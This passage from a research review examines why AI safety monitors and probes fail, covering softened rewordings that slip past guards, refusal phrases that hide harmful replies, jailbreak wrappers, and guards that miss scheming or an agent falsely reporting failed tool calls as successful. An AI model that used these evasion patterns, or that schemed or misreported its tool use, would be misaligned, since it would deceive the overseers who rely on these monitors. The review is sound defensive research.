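Karne's reply relies on the model's answers, which usually helped with the original request despite the softer wording. The model refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer form. Two automated graders compared the answers with the original requests, and for 297 of the 344 (86%), both rated at least one answer harmful. Two people then read a sample of 200 answers next to the original requests. One judged that all 198 answers they rated gave usable help with the original request, and the other judged that 194 of 200 did.

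The same two people also checked 100 sets of three versions. One judged that the versions asked for the same thing in 97% of the sets, and the other in 100%. They usually picked the indirect version as the least explicit, but they put all three in the intended order in only 38% and 33% of the sets, compared with 17% expected from guessing. The distinction between direct and blunt is therefore unreliable. This matters less because most of the rise in every monitor's flag rate came between the indirect and direct versions.

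The graded answers address the objection fairly well for the target model, but they are less conclusive about the monitors, which see only the request. A novelist might send some of the indirect requests in good faith, but few innocent people would send a request that openly mentions breaking the law and getting away with it. Stated malice is therefore evidence of harm, and a monitor that ignored it would lose information. In this respect, explicitness is more like the name of a poison than a refusal phrase. The monitors probably err by giving explicitness too much weight.

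A looser threshold catches some of the missed requests. When Karne allowed WildGuard to flag 1% of ordinary requests, it passed 177 of the 344 requests in a form that the model answered. At 10%, it passed only 39. But few services could tolerate false alarms on a tenth of their ordinary traffic.

### Changing the activations instead of the words

Karne also measured how wording affects activations inside the models. The average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests gives a "harm direction", and a request's position along it is its harm reading. For the 344 requests, the reading in the target model fell by 3.8 standard deviations from the blunt version to the version it answered, and the reading in Qwen3Guard fell by 2.1. The model and the guard therefore tend to fail on the same requests.

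Karne tested whether bluntness itself changes the verdict by using steering, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's activations while it processes a text. The pattern was the average difference between Qwen3Guard's activations on the blunt and indirect versions of half the requests. The test used indirect requests from the other half, limited to those the target model had answered, and left their text unchanged. At a strength of 1, the added pattern was as large as the average shift from indirect to blunt.

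| Strength | Indirect-to-blunt shift | Same shift without the harm direction | Shift from harmless requests | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

The random direction is a control, like a neutral edit. It disturbed the activations by the same amount but barely changed the share of requests flagged, so the disturbance alone does not explain the change in verdicts. Removing the harm direction from the shift left about half of the shift's effect at strengths of 0.2 and 0.5.

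The column for harmless requests best addresses the objection about milder requests. Karne had a language model rewrite 450 ordinary requests at the same three levels of explicitness and calculated the shift from those alone. These requests have no harmful aim that could be stated more or less openly, yet the resulting shift made the guard flag nearly as many requests and raised its harm reading by 3.8 standard deviations at full strength. Blunt wording and harm therefore seem to overlap inside the guard even when the text is harmless.

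This was one type of intervention on one guard. Information about harm may be spread over several directions, so the rest of the shift may still contain some of it after one direction is removed. Karne describes the result as consistent with the other findings, not as proof of them.

### When the writing model has learned the shortcut

A monitor can also fail because the model that writes the output has learned a misleading correlation. The clearest evidence concerns hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. Many hallucination detectors look for signs that the model had low confidence in its answer, and these signs can disappear when a misleading correlation gives the model high confidence in a false answer.

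In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people, each with a birthplace, an employer and four other attributes, and trained small language models on descriptions of 10,000 of them. They used a number ρ between 0 and 1 to control how closely surnames were linked to attributes. A person's surname determined the attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the researchers picked a value at random.

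Suppose there are 100 possible birthplaces. Among people with a given surname, the share who come from the place linked to it is then

ρ + (1 − ρ)/100.

This is 1% when ρ is 0 and 90.1% when ρ is 0.9. When asked about a person who was not in the training data, a model that has learned these frequencies will have about 1% confidence in any one birthplace if ρ is 0, and about 90% confidence in the linked birthplace if ρ is 0.9. A detector that relies on confidence has to distinguish these guesses from facts the model has memorized, where its confidence may be close to 100%. That is easy when the guesses have 1% confidence but much harder when they have 90%.

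Wang and colleagues tested whether detectors could separate answers about known people from answers about invented people, whom they created by changing a known person's middle name. The detectors were several measures of the model's uncertainty, a score based on its attention patterns, and a linear probe. They did worse as ρ increased, and at 0.9 most no longer had reasonable precision. The same happened when the researchers taught the invented facts to an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters.

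Style had a similar effect in another version of the experiment, where the wording of a question correlated with the attribute it asked about. One detector used perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the model assigns to its own words. Its AUROC was close to 1 without the correlation and fell sharply as the correlation grew stronger.

This design supports a firmer conclusion about training data than the comparison of guard models does, because Wang and colleagues changed only the strength of the correlation, while Feng and colleagues had to compare finished guards that differed in many ways.

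The paper also proves a result for a simplified case, kernel regression, which theorists use to approximate very wide neural networks. In one region of the inputs, a shortcut predicts the label correctly 99% of the time. The labels are 1 and −1, so the best average prediction there has a size of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. As the training data grows, the model's confidence approaches 0.98 throughout the region, including on inputs it has never seen. A detector that flags answers with confidence below a fixed threshold under 0.98 will therefore miss the hallucinations in that region, and adding training data won't help it catch them.

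Researchers can't set ρ for a commercial model, so Wang and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. They divided the number of articles that mention both the subjects of a question and those of the model's answer by the number that mention either. In one example, the model was asked which society had elected a particular computer scientist in 2020. It named the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The overlap with "computer scientist" was 0.0785 for the wrong answer and 0.0099 for the right one.

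When the overlap was higher, models including GPT-5 reported more confidence and repeated the same answer more often over ten runs. On the questions with the highest overlap, most detectors were barely better than chance. Those questions may differ from the rest in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than the controlled experiment. It still suggests that repeating a question, like rerunning a monitor, mostly catches random mistakes.

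### How often the feature occurs

Editing a feature shows how it affects the monitor, but not how often it appears in real traffic, because the researchers choose how often it appears in the experiment.

The frequency determines how much a confounder matters. WildGuard missed 32.6% of the harmful replies in WildGuardTest before anyone edited them, and refusal phrases caused it to miss another 37.7%. If a share s of the harmful replies in some service contained a refusal with the same effect, the miss rate would be about 32.6% + 37.7% × s:

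| Harmful replies with a refusal | Miss rate | Share of misses due to the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33.0% | 1% |
| 10% | 36.4% | 10% |
| 50% | 51.5% | 37% |

This calculation assumes that refusals caused none of the original misses, which may not be quite right. It also doesn't explain those misses, because an edit tests only the features someone thought to change.

There is little evidence about what share of monitor errors misleading features cause. When Hu and colleagues sorted GPT-5's errors on unedited replies, safety language that hid remaining harm was the main pattern in only 5 of 76 misses, but GPT-5 may be less sensitive to such language than WildGuard. Feng and colleagues caution that the benchmarks they used may not capture the variety of real applications.

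The share s also depends on who is using the service. If an attacker got the model to put a refusal in every reply, s would be 1, and WildGuard would miss about 70% of the harmful replies.

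## Tests on unfamiliar data, and what activation probes really read

Testing a monitor on data from a new source can reveal a confounder that nobody has thought of, which testing it on edited texts cannot. If the monitor depends on accidental features of its training data, its accuracy should fall on data that lacks them, but accuracy can also fall for other reasons.

### Why a random split hides confounders

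Developers usually shuffle their labelled examples, train on most of them and test on the rest. Shuffling gives both parts the same accidental features. If the developers in the two-cue example set aside a random 2,000 examples for testing, the misleading cue will match the label in roughly 94% to 96% of them, about as often as in the training data, so the test can't reveal the shortcut.

Cross-validation repeats the split several times so that every example is used for testing. This makes the result depend less on any one split, but every test set still resembles its training set. A stricter method is to train on all the datasets except one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset.

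### Holding out whole datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied the stricter method to activation probes that read requests, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. Some prompts contained harmful requests, jailbreaks or attempts to extract a secret password. Others contained prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails or other material that an AI agent processes. The rest were ordinary requests and emails.

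A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on held-out datasets. On three other models, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

The datasets made a shortcut easy to learn. Of the 17 that remained after Fomin merged two for this test, six contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones. Based on the datasets' sizes, a rule that identified which dataset a prompt came from and assigned that dataset's more common label would be right about 90% of the time, without checking whether the prompt was harmful.

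Six datasets came with their own test sets, which allows a comparison by dataset (though the two columns use different samples):

| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy when in training | Accuracy when held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (office emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
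| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The false-alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4% on Enron, which contains no attacks, and the miss rate rose from 0.5% to 20.6% on Mosscap, which contains only attacks.

Holding out a dataset also changes the correlations in the remaining data. Without Enron, most of the emails left in the training data probably contained attacks, so a probe could have learned to treat email format as a sign of danger. Some of the false alarms on Enron may therefore come from a shortcut that the test created. The pooled AUROC also combines scores from different probes, one for each held-out dataset. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another, so part of the fall may come from mismatched scales.

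The test can also be too easy, because a held-out dataset exposes a confounder only if the dataset lacks the accidental feature. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained to detect lies about one subject had an AUROC of 1.000 on two other subjects. But the lies about all three subjects followed the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

### Features that depend on one dataset

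To find out what the probes relied on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any text. Ideally each feature corresponds to one concept, such as role play. Fomin trained a linear classifier on these features, then retrained it with each dataset left out. The retention score of feature j is

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ),

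where wⱼ is the feature's weight when all the datasets are present, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight without dataset i. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0, which barely changes when most datasets are left out but drops to 0.3 without one of them. Its retention is 0.3/2.0 = 0.15.

Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. These shortcuts made up 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. The Llama figure depends a lot on the cutoff, since it would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

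A separate classifier identified the dataset a prompt came from, using its activations, with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The activations therefore contain plenty of information about the prompt's source, but this doesn't show that the probes use it. The harm probe provides somewhat better evidence that they do, since 9.2% of the length of its weight vector lay in the directions that best identify the dataset, compared with 0.4% for random directions.

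Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier, which should have shown whether they cause the gap, but the result was inconclusive. Average AUROC on held-out datasets changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features could substitute for the ones removed. Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap, and none of the standard fixes in the study closed it.

A feature can also have a low retention score even if it detects real attacks. Six of the 14 shortcut features depended on Mosscap, which supplied nearly all the attempts to extract a password. A feature that really detected such attempts would lose its weight without Mosscap and count as a shortcut. But every Mosscap prompt came with the same system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), so the features might have been detecting that instead. The retention score would be low in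 both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

### Harder items and new kinds of harm

A monitor may do worse on a new dataset simply because the items are harder. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but when Fomin held out each in turn, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench.

A monitor may also face a kind of harm that was absent from its training data. Fomin tested this by leaving whole categories out of training. When both AdvBench and HarmBench were left out, accuracy on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so examples of the same kind of harm had been helping. But leaving out every jailbreak dataset lowered accuracy on jailbreaks only from 70.8% to 69.8%, and leaving out every prompt injection dataset lowered accuracy on prompt injections only from 62.3% to 61.6%. The probe had therefore gained almost nothing from other datasets of the same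 kind of attack. It may have learned the peculiarities of each dataset, or the attacks within a category may just have had little in common.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested guard models on whole conversations, including the replies. Public guards have trained on so much data that it is hard to know what would be new to them. The researchers therefore trained their own guards on 85,164 conversations and kept seven kinds of failure out of the training data. They set the threshold so that a guard flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. A guard built on Gemma 2 9B caught these shares of the unsafe ones:

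| Kind of failure | Caught |
|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% |
| Scheming | 37.1% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% |

The average for the seven unfamiliar kinds is 31.3%. The paper's average of 38.8% includes the familiar conversations. Noise from training doesn't seem to be the cause. When the researchers trained five guards and used the highest of their scores, the average was 29.5%, because the guards' outputs were highly correlated.

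The researchers suspect that the guard missed lies about tools because it had learned a shortcut. In their example, calls to outside software always succeeded in the training data and were always labelled "safe", so the guard learned to treat conversations with such calls as safe. It then passed conversations in which a call failed and the model claimed it had succeeded.

The guard's misses on insecure code are harder to attribute to a confounder. Nothing in its training data indicated that writing insecure code counts as unsafe, so the guard may not have learned that rule, rather than having learned a misleading one. It also flagged none of 500 harmless conversations in Swahili. The guard may give a low score to anything that doesn't resemble the harm it was trained on, which would explain its misses on tools as well as a confounder would.

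### A judgment of the request or a plan to refuse

An activation probe may detect that the monitored model is about to refuse, rather than that the request is harmful. A separate guard cannot have this confounder, because it doesn't read the monitored model's activations. Models refuse most openly harmful requests, so a probe that detects upcoming refusals will look like a good detector of harm. But it will fail when the model is about to comply with a harmful request, which is when the operator most needs it.

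Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, write the score that a probe on model m gives to request x as

sₘ(x) = aₘJₘ(x) + bₘPₘ(x) + ε.

J is a judgment of how harmful the request is, P is the model's plan (its tendency to refuse the request), and ε is everything else. The weights a and b show how much J and P contribute. Nobody can calculate the weights from the scores alone, because the judgment and the plan depend on many of the same features. The researchers instead used requests on which models disagree.

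Take all the requests that model A refused and model B answered, or the reverse. Let π(A,B) be the AUROC with which A's probe predicts A's refusals on these requests, and π(B,A) the same for B. The disagreement statistic is

Π = π(A,B) + π(B,A) − 1.

Suppose both probes give identical scores based only on the request, and these scores predict A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7. B refused exactly the requests that A answered, so the same scores predict B's refusals with an AUROC of 0.3, and Π is 0. If each probe instead predicts its own model's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7, Π is 0.4.

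The study covered 15 open models and 38 activation readers, which differed in design, training data and the token they read. Some read the last token of the user's request, and others read the last token before the reply, which belongs to the fixed text that opens the model's turn. Latent Guard compares a request's activations with averages for harmful and harmless requests. Its Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply, so moving the monitor a few tokens later changed what it measured. For comparison, Π was 0.45 for the probability that the model's first token would begin a refusal, which is close to a pure measure of the model's plan.

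One harmless request asked for synonyms of "happy" that the writer could "murder" in an essay. On Llama-3-8B, which answered the request, Latent Guard raised a false alarm only at the end of the request, presumably because of the violent word. On Gemma-3-12B, which refused, the false alarm came only at the point just before the reply, where Latent Guard copied the model's mistake.

Readers detected more harm at the later position. With the threshold set to flag as many harmless requests as the model refused, Latent Guard caught a median of 44% of harmful requests there, while the models themselves refused 32%. Every reader that clearly beat the refusals had a Π of at least 0.25. Part of the advantage arose because the researchers counted refusals by searching replies for stock phrases. An audit of 135 replies that counted as answers found that only 13 gave harmful help.

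The statistic cannot distinguish a judgment of the request from any part of the plan to refuse that all the models share.

### What a word count can do

A probe's score may also provide only information available from the text alone. To check this, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar trained text-only classifiers on the same examples as the probes. One counted words and pairs of words, giving more weight to those rare across the data. Others used sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that a small language model produces to represent a text's meaning.

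On familiar kinds of requests, activation monitors had an AUROC of at least 0.998, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 for the embedding classifiers and 0.96 to 0.98 for the word counter. Because counting words works so well here, these results are only weak evidence that a probe detects more than vocabulary.

The researchers then used 2,248 requests whose wording pointed the wrong way. The harmful ones used slang, gave a respectable-sounding reason or came wrapped in a jailbreak. The harmless ones had similar jailbreak wrappers or contained violent words. Latent Guard in its published form fell to between 0.54 and 0.71, depending on the model. The table gives medians for monitors that read the end of the request, compared with text-only classifiers. All of them except Llama Guard 3 trained on the same 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless requests:

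| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 0.65 | 24% |
| Word counts | 0.75 | 24% |
| Sentence embeddings, linear classifier | 0.79 | 33% |
| Sentence embeddings, small neural network | 0.81 | 35% |
| Linear probe | 0.81 | 32% |
| Small neural network probe | 0.81 | 36% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 40% |

The last column again shows results at the false-alarm rate of the model's own refusals, which caught 32% of the harmful requests. So the probes did about as well as classifiers with no access to the model, and no better than the model's refusals.

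The jailbreak wrappers are the clearest case of a misleading feature, because they surrounded both harmful and harmless requests. At its published threshold, Latent Guard on Gemma-3-12B missed 11% of the harmful requests and flagged 79% of the harmless ones. On Qwen3-32B, it missed 80% of the harmful requests and flagged 3% of the harmless ones. The miss rate and false-alarm rate of a monitor that flags at random add up to 100%. Latent Guard's add up to 90% on Gemma and 83% on Qwen. The wrapper apparently affected the score more than the request inside it did, and in opposite directions on the two models.

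The probes did detect some information that the embedding classifiers missed. On harmful requests with a persuasive justification, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the linear embedding classifier's, and the probe did better in all 15 models. The study tested only fairly simple probes at two positions, so a more complex probe might detect more information.

### One tag in the prompt

In a much smaller experiment, a probe's perfect score depended on a few words. A researcher trained the probe to detect monitoring awareness, meaning whether a model's activations reflect that someone is monitoring the conversation. A single tag in the system prompt distinguished monitored conversations from unmonitored ones. The probe's AUROC was 1.00, but it fell to 0.50 when the researcher deleted the tag. Deleting a random stretch of the same length from the prompt barely lowered it.

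The probe depended on the tag. But the tag was also the model's only source of information about monitoring, so even a perfect probe for awareness would have fallen to 0.50 without it. A researcher could test whether the probe detects awareness or just the tag by announcing the monitoring in different words and checking whether the probe still works.

Probes for evaluation awareness, which should detect whether a model treats a prompt as a test, have a similar problem. Researchers often train them on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, which also differ in layout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) tested linear probes in one small model and warns that such probes may be detecting the layout. This may be fixable, since *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites work by Devbunova in which training on pairs that separated layout from context recovered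 a genuine signal.

### Probes that do worse than chance

If the items in a new test are merely harder, a monitor's AUROC should fall towards 0.5. An AUROC far below 0.5 is much better evidence of a confounder, because it means that the monitor usually scores the items it should flag lower than the items it shouldn't.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found such scores in probes that read model outputs. They collected 8,916 replies from three models. Each model answered factual questions truthfully as a helpful assistant and falsely in the role of, for example, a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers counted a reply as a lie if it contradicted what the model says by default.

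In the original data, the system prompt alone gave away the label, because every lie followed an instruction to play a role. The researchers removed this clue by placing both the true and the false answer after the same role-play prompt. In another test, they made the right answer break a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obey it. For example, when the instruction was to use square brackets, the answers to 7 + 6 were "(13)" and "[11]". These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

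| How the probe was trained | Original prompts | Same role-play prompt | Right answer breaks instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Stories with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

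On the formatting test, the last probe in the table rated the wrong answer as more truthful in 97% of comparisons. The sums were easy, so difficulty can't explain this result. The probes had apparently learned to associate following instructions with truth. The test completely reverses the usual link between following instructions and truth, so it shows that the confounder exists but not how many errors it causes in ordinary use.

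The researchers also trained a probe on examples in which the instructions demanded a false answer. It scored 0.98 with the shared role-play prompt and 1.00 on the formatting test. The second result is unsurprising because the training data broke the same link as the test. Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the formatting test and two similar ones, but its AUROC with the shared role-play prompt was only 0.17.

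Similar probes also raise false alarms on honest text. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) tested published deception probes on sarcasm, role play, and replies in which a model merely recited or translated a deceptive line. The probes often flagged a large share of these examples as deceptive.

### When the model changes under the probe

Updating a model changes its activations, so a probe's input can also become unfamiliar when the text stays the same. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such updates by adding random noise to the embeddings of human-written comments. The AUROC of a classifier for toxic comments fell from 0.85 to 0.50, but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifier was more than 80% confident in 72% of its errors, so an operator who watched only for low confidence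 would have missed most of them.

The noise was much larger than the paper suggests. The paper says the noise turns the embedding by about 1°. But its formula adds a typical random error of 0.02 to each of 896 numbers, for a combined length of 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6. Since the embedding has a length of 1, this turns it by about 31°.

Real updates do less damage. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained probes on two models and reused them without retraining after the models were updated. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, did so in 43% to 54% of cases. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the activations still contained the information in a different form.

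A probe's false-alarm rate can rise sharply even when its AUROC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probe thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate on requests and then applied 16 public model updates, which gave 18 comparisons. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058, but the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and, in the worst case, rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

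For example, if the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update then raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new average, and the monitor flags about 15% of harmless requests. The AUROC doesn't change, because the requests are still ranked in the same order.

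In the first nine comparisons, Shire and Kim restored the original false-alarm rate by resetting the threshold using stored harmless requests. The extra false alarms were systematic, but they were caused by a change in the model rather than a misleading feature of the text.

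## Predicting errors from features, with a worked diagnosis

If a monitor's errors are random, features of the text should not predict which unsafe outputs it misses or which safe outputs it flags. Researchers can test this by training a second model to predict the errors from those features, then trying it on outputs it has not seen. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 on the unseen outputs means that some of the errors follow a pattern. This method can search through thousands of features, whereas edited texts test one at a time.

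Misses and false alarms need separate tests. Suppose a monitor misses 20% of 500 unsafe outputs and flags 3% of 9,500 safe ones, and the errors are random within each group. A second model that only recognised harm would still predict errors in the combined set with an AUROC of about 0.61, because unsafe outputs have the higher error rate. It would do no better than chance within either group.

*MetaErr* (2026) trains a second model to predict the errors of neural networks in general. The method needs only the first network's predictions on a held-out set, so an operator could use it on a guard whose supplier doesn't disclose its internals. But predicting the errors does not prove that a confounder caused them, since disputable labels, hard cases and missing information can also make errors predictable.

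### Auditing the residuals

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, call the second model an auditor and train it on the first model's residuals. A residual is the score minus the correct label. If "unsafe" counts as 1 and "safe" as 0, an unsafe output with a score of 0.1 has a residual of −0.9, and a safe output with a score of 0.7 has a residual of 0.7. The auditor learns a function h that gives each item a number between −1 and 1 and tries to match the pattern of the residuals. The classifier passes the audit if

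E[h(x)(f(x) − y(x))] ≤ α,

where E is the average over the whole population of items (estimated from fresh data), f(x) is the classifier's score, y(x) is the label and α is a small tolerance. Suppose the auditor returns −1 for outputs with an educational tone and 0 for all others. If a tenth of outputs have that tone and the monitor scores them 0.3 too low on average, the left side is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and the monitor fails at any tolerance below that.

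Kim and colleagues used simple auditors (ridge regression and decision trees) on classifiers of faces, medical records and incomes. They audited high-scoring and low-scoring items separately, since false positives and false negatives may have different causes. This split suits an operator, who knows the monitor's verdict on a new output but not the correct label. It is less suitable for diagnosis because, among the outputs a monitor passed, any sign of harm it overlooked will separate the misses from the correct passes, whether or not a misleading feature was involved.

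Residuals in opposite directions can also cancel. Kim and colleagues took their standard from *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), which also defines a stricter one, multicalibration, that requires scores to match the true rate within every group at every score level. The choice of groups still matters. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) examined a predictor of whether a model's answers were correct. On 87 computer-security answers, its average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% were correct, so it looked well calibrated. But among answers where the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible options, only 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest.

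The same researchers tried their method on a safety judge, Qwen3-8B, which scored replies from BeaverTails, a public dataset with human safety labels. They fitted corrections to its scores and tested them on 4,680 other replies, using the Brier score, the average squared gap between score and label. Corrections by topic lowered the Brier score from 0.166 to 0.107. Adding groups based on the judge's written reasoning lowered it to 0.102, although the scores became less well calibrated in the worst topic.

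The drop to 0.107 is weak evidence that topics predict the judge's errors, because applying the same correction to every reply might have achieved most of it. When Fedorova and colleagues tested the method on exam questions, a single overall correction lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.137, and correcting by topic lowered it only a little further, to 0.127. They did not try an overall correction in their safety test.

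A single feature can predict some of a deployed classifier's errors. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) compared human labels with verdicts from Perspective, a widely used classifier of toxic comments. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it wrongly flagged comments more often when people disclosed their race or ethnicity, with a correlation of 0.121. Correlations with rare errors are usually small, even for a feature that makes those errors much more common. In the invented case below, one feature makes false alarms 16 times as common, but its correlation with them is only 0.26.

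### Searching for error-prone groups

Slice discovery is the search for groups of items on which a classifier does unusually badly. *Domino* (2022) requires each group to share a concept that an expert would recognise. In *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), Wang, Adebayo and colleagues also want the errors in a group to be "wrong for the same reason", so their method groups items that the training data influenced in similar ways.

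Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, applied slice discovery to a toxicity classifier that reads online comments. Their algorithm links each item to its nearest neighbours in meaning, then picks a set of items that have large errors and many links to each other. It searched toxic and non-toxic comments separately:

| | Error rate overall | Error rate in the group found |
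|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (misses) | 38.8% | 74.8% |
| Non-toxic comments (false alarms) | 9.1% | 39.2% |

To interpret the group of toxic comments, the researchers gave ChatGPT ten comments from it and ten from toxic comments in general, then checked its answer themselves. Most comments in the group spoke positively about minorities. The classifier apparently treated this attitude as a sign that a comment was harmless, even when it was toxic.

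An algorithm that searches for groups of items with high error rates will find some even if the errors are random, so the description of a group needs testing on new items. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested such descriptions for a model that detects objects in photographs. Fifteen people looked at 40 groups of images and wrote 180 hypotheses about where the model failed. The researchers then measured the model's accuracy on new images that matched each hypothesis. People were right more often when they saw groups found by an algorithm than when they saw a random sample of errors. But a hypothesis that fitted more of the images in its group was no more likely to be right, and different people often described the same group differently.

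Suppose an algorithm finds 50 replies about medicine, and the monitor misjudged 40 of them. The monitor may still be accurate on the thousand other medical replies that the algorithm left out. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that a model that does badly on a discovered group often does not do badly on the full set of examples that fit the group's description.

People can help to define a group by confirming which items belong to it. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested how many confirmations an algorithm needs, using known groups of comments from a toxicity dataset. A few hundred were enough for the algorithm to identify comments that mentioned women or Christians. With fewer than a thousand, it barely improved at identifying some groups defined by readers' reactions, such as disagreement. Searches of this kind may therefore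 find trigger words more easily than a misleading tone.

### How UNMASK proposes and tests shortcuts

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate the whole process, from proposing a feature to testing whether it affects the verdict. They tried it on two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they trained to label online comments as toxic or not and to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

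First, GPT-4o reads small batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. For example, a rule might return true if a comment contains "idiot" or "stupid". Another language model checks whether the code matches the pattern's description, and GPT-4o rewrites the code if it doesn't. The software removes duplicate rules, including those with similar descriptions that match mostly the same texts.

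Next, the software runs every rule on 5,000 examples and tests whether its results correlate with a label. A rule must pass this test twice, first on 70% of the examples and then on the other 30%. Ravuru and Srivastava keep the ten best rules, which at this stage have only been shown to correlate with the label.

To test whether a classifier uses a pattern, the software takes examples in which the pattern suggests the wrong label, such as harmless comments that contain an insult. If the classifier gives these examples that wrong label more often than it gives the same label to texts without the pattern, the pattern predicts its errors. GPT-4o then edits the pattern out of some texts while trying to preserve the correct label. The software uses the pattern's rule to confirm that the pattern is gone, and the other language model labels the edited text without seeing the original label. A pattern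 counts as a cause if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by at least 3 percentage points on average and a statistical test indicates that the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Stage | Sentence pairs | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns proposed | 625 | 1,695 |
| Left after the first removal of duplicates | 395 | 506 |
| Left after checking the code | 301 | 418 |
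| Left after the second removal of duplicates | 172 | 223 |
| Kept after the statistical tests | 10 | 10 |
| Predicted errors, in either model | 10 | 10 |
| Confirmed by edits, BERT | 9 | 10 |
| Confirmed by edits, RoBERTa | 6 | 10 |

On sentence pairs, all ten patterns predicted RoBERTa's errors, but edits confirmed only six as causes. Some of the other four may have real effects that the test was too small to detect. For both models, edits did not confirm the pattern most strongly linked to a label, but only 27 edited pairs were available to test it.

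Seven of the ten patterns in the toxicity data concerned identity, such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Searching for single words associated with toxicity would have missed them, since the top ten such words were all insults. Edits that removed a pattern lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 to 67 percentage points in one training run, but these figures overstate the effect of individual patterns because the edits usually removed several at once. When the edits removed only one pattern at a time, nine of the ten still had a clear effect on BERT. Retraining BERT's last layer on examples balanced using those nine patterns raised its accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% on the combination of identity and label where it was least accurate.

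Derogatory words had the largest effect, but whether they are misleading is debatable. A human reviewer judged that 49 of 50 edited comments kept their original label, but removing the insults from a toxic comment may still make it milder, so that it deserves a lower score. Ravuru and Srivastava argue that words of praise or complaint are part of what a film-review classifier should measure, and they found no shortcuts there with their edits. Much the same argument applies to insults in a toxicity classifier.

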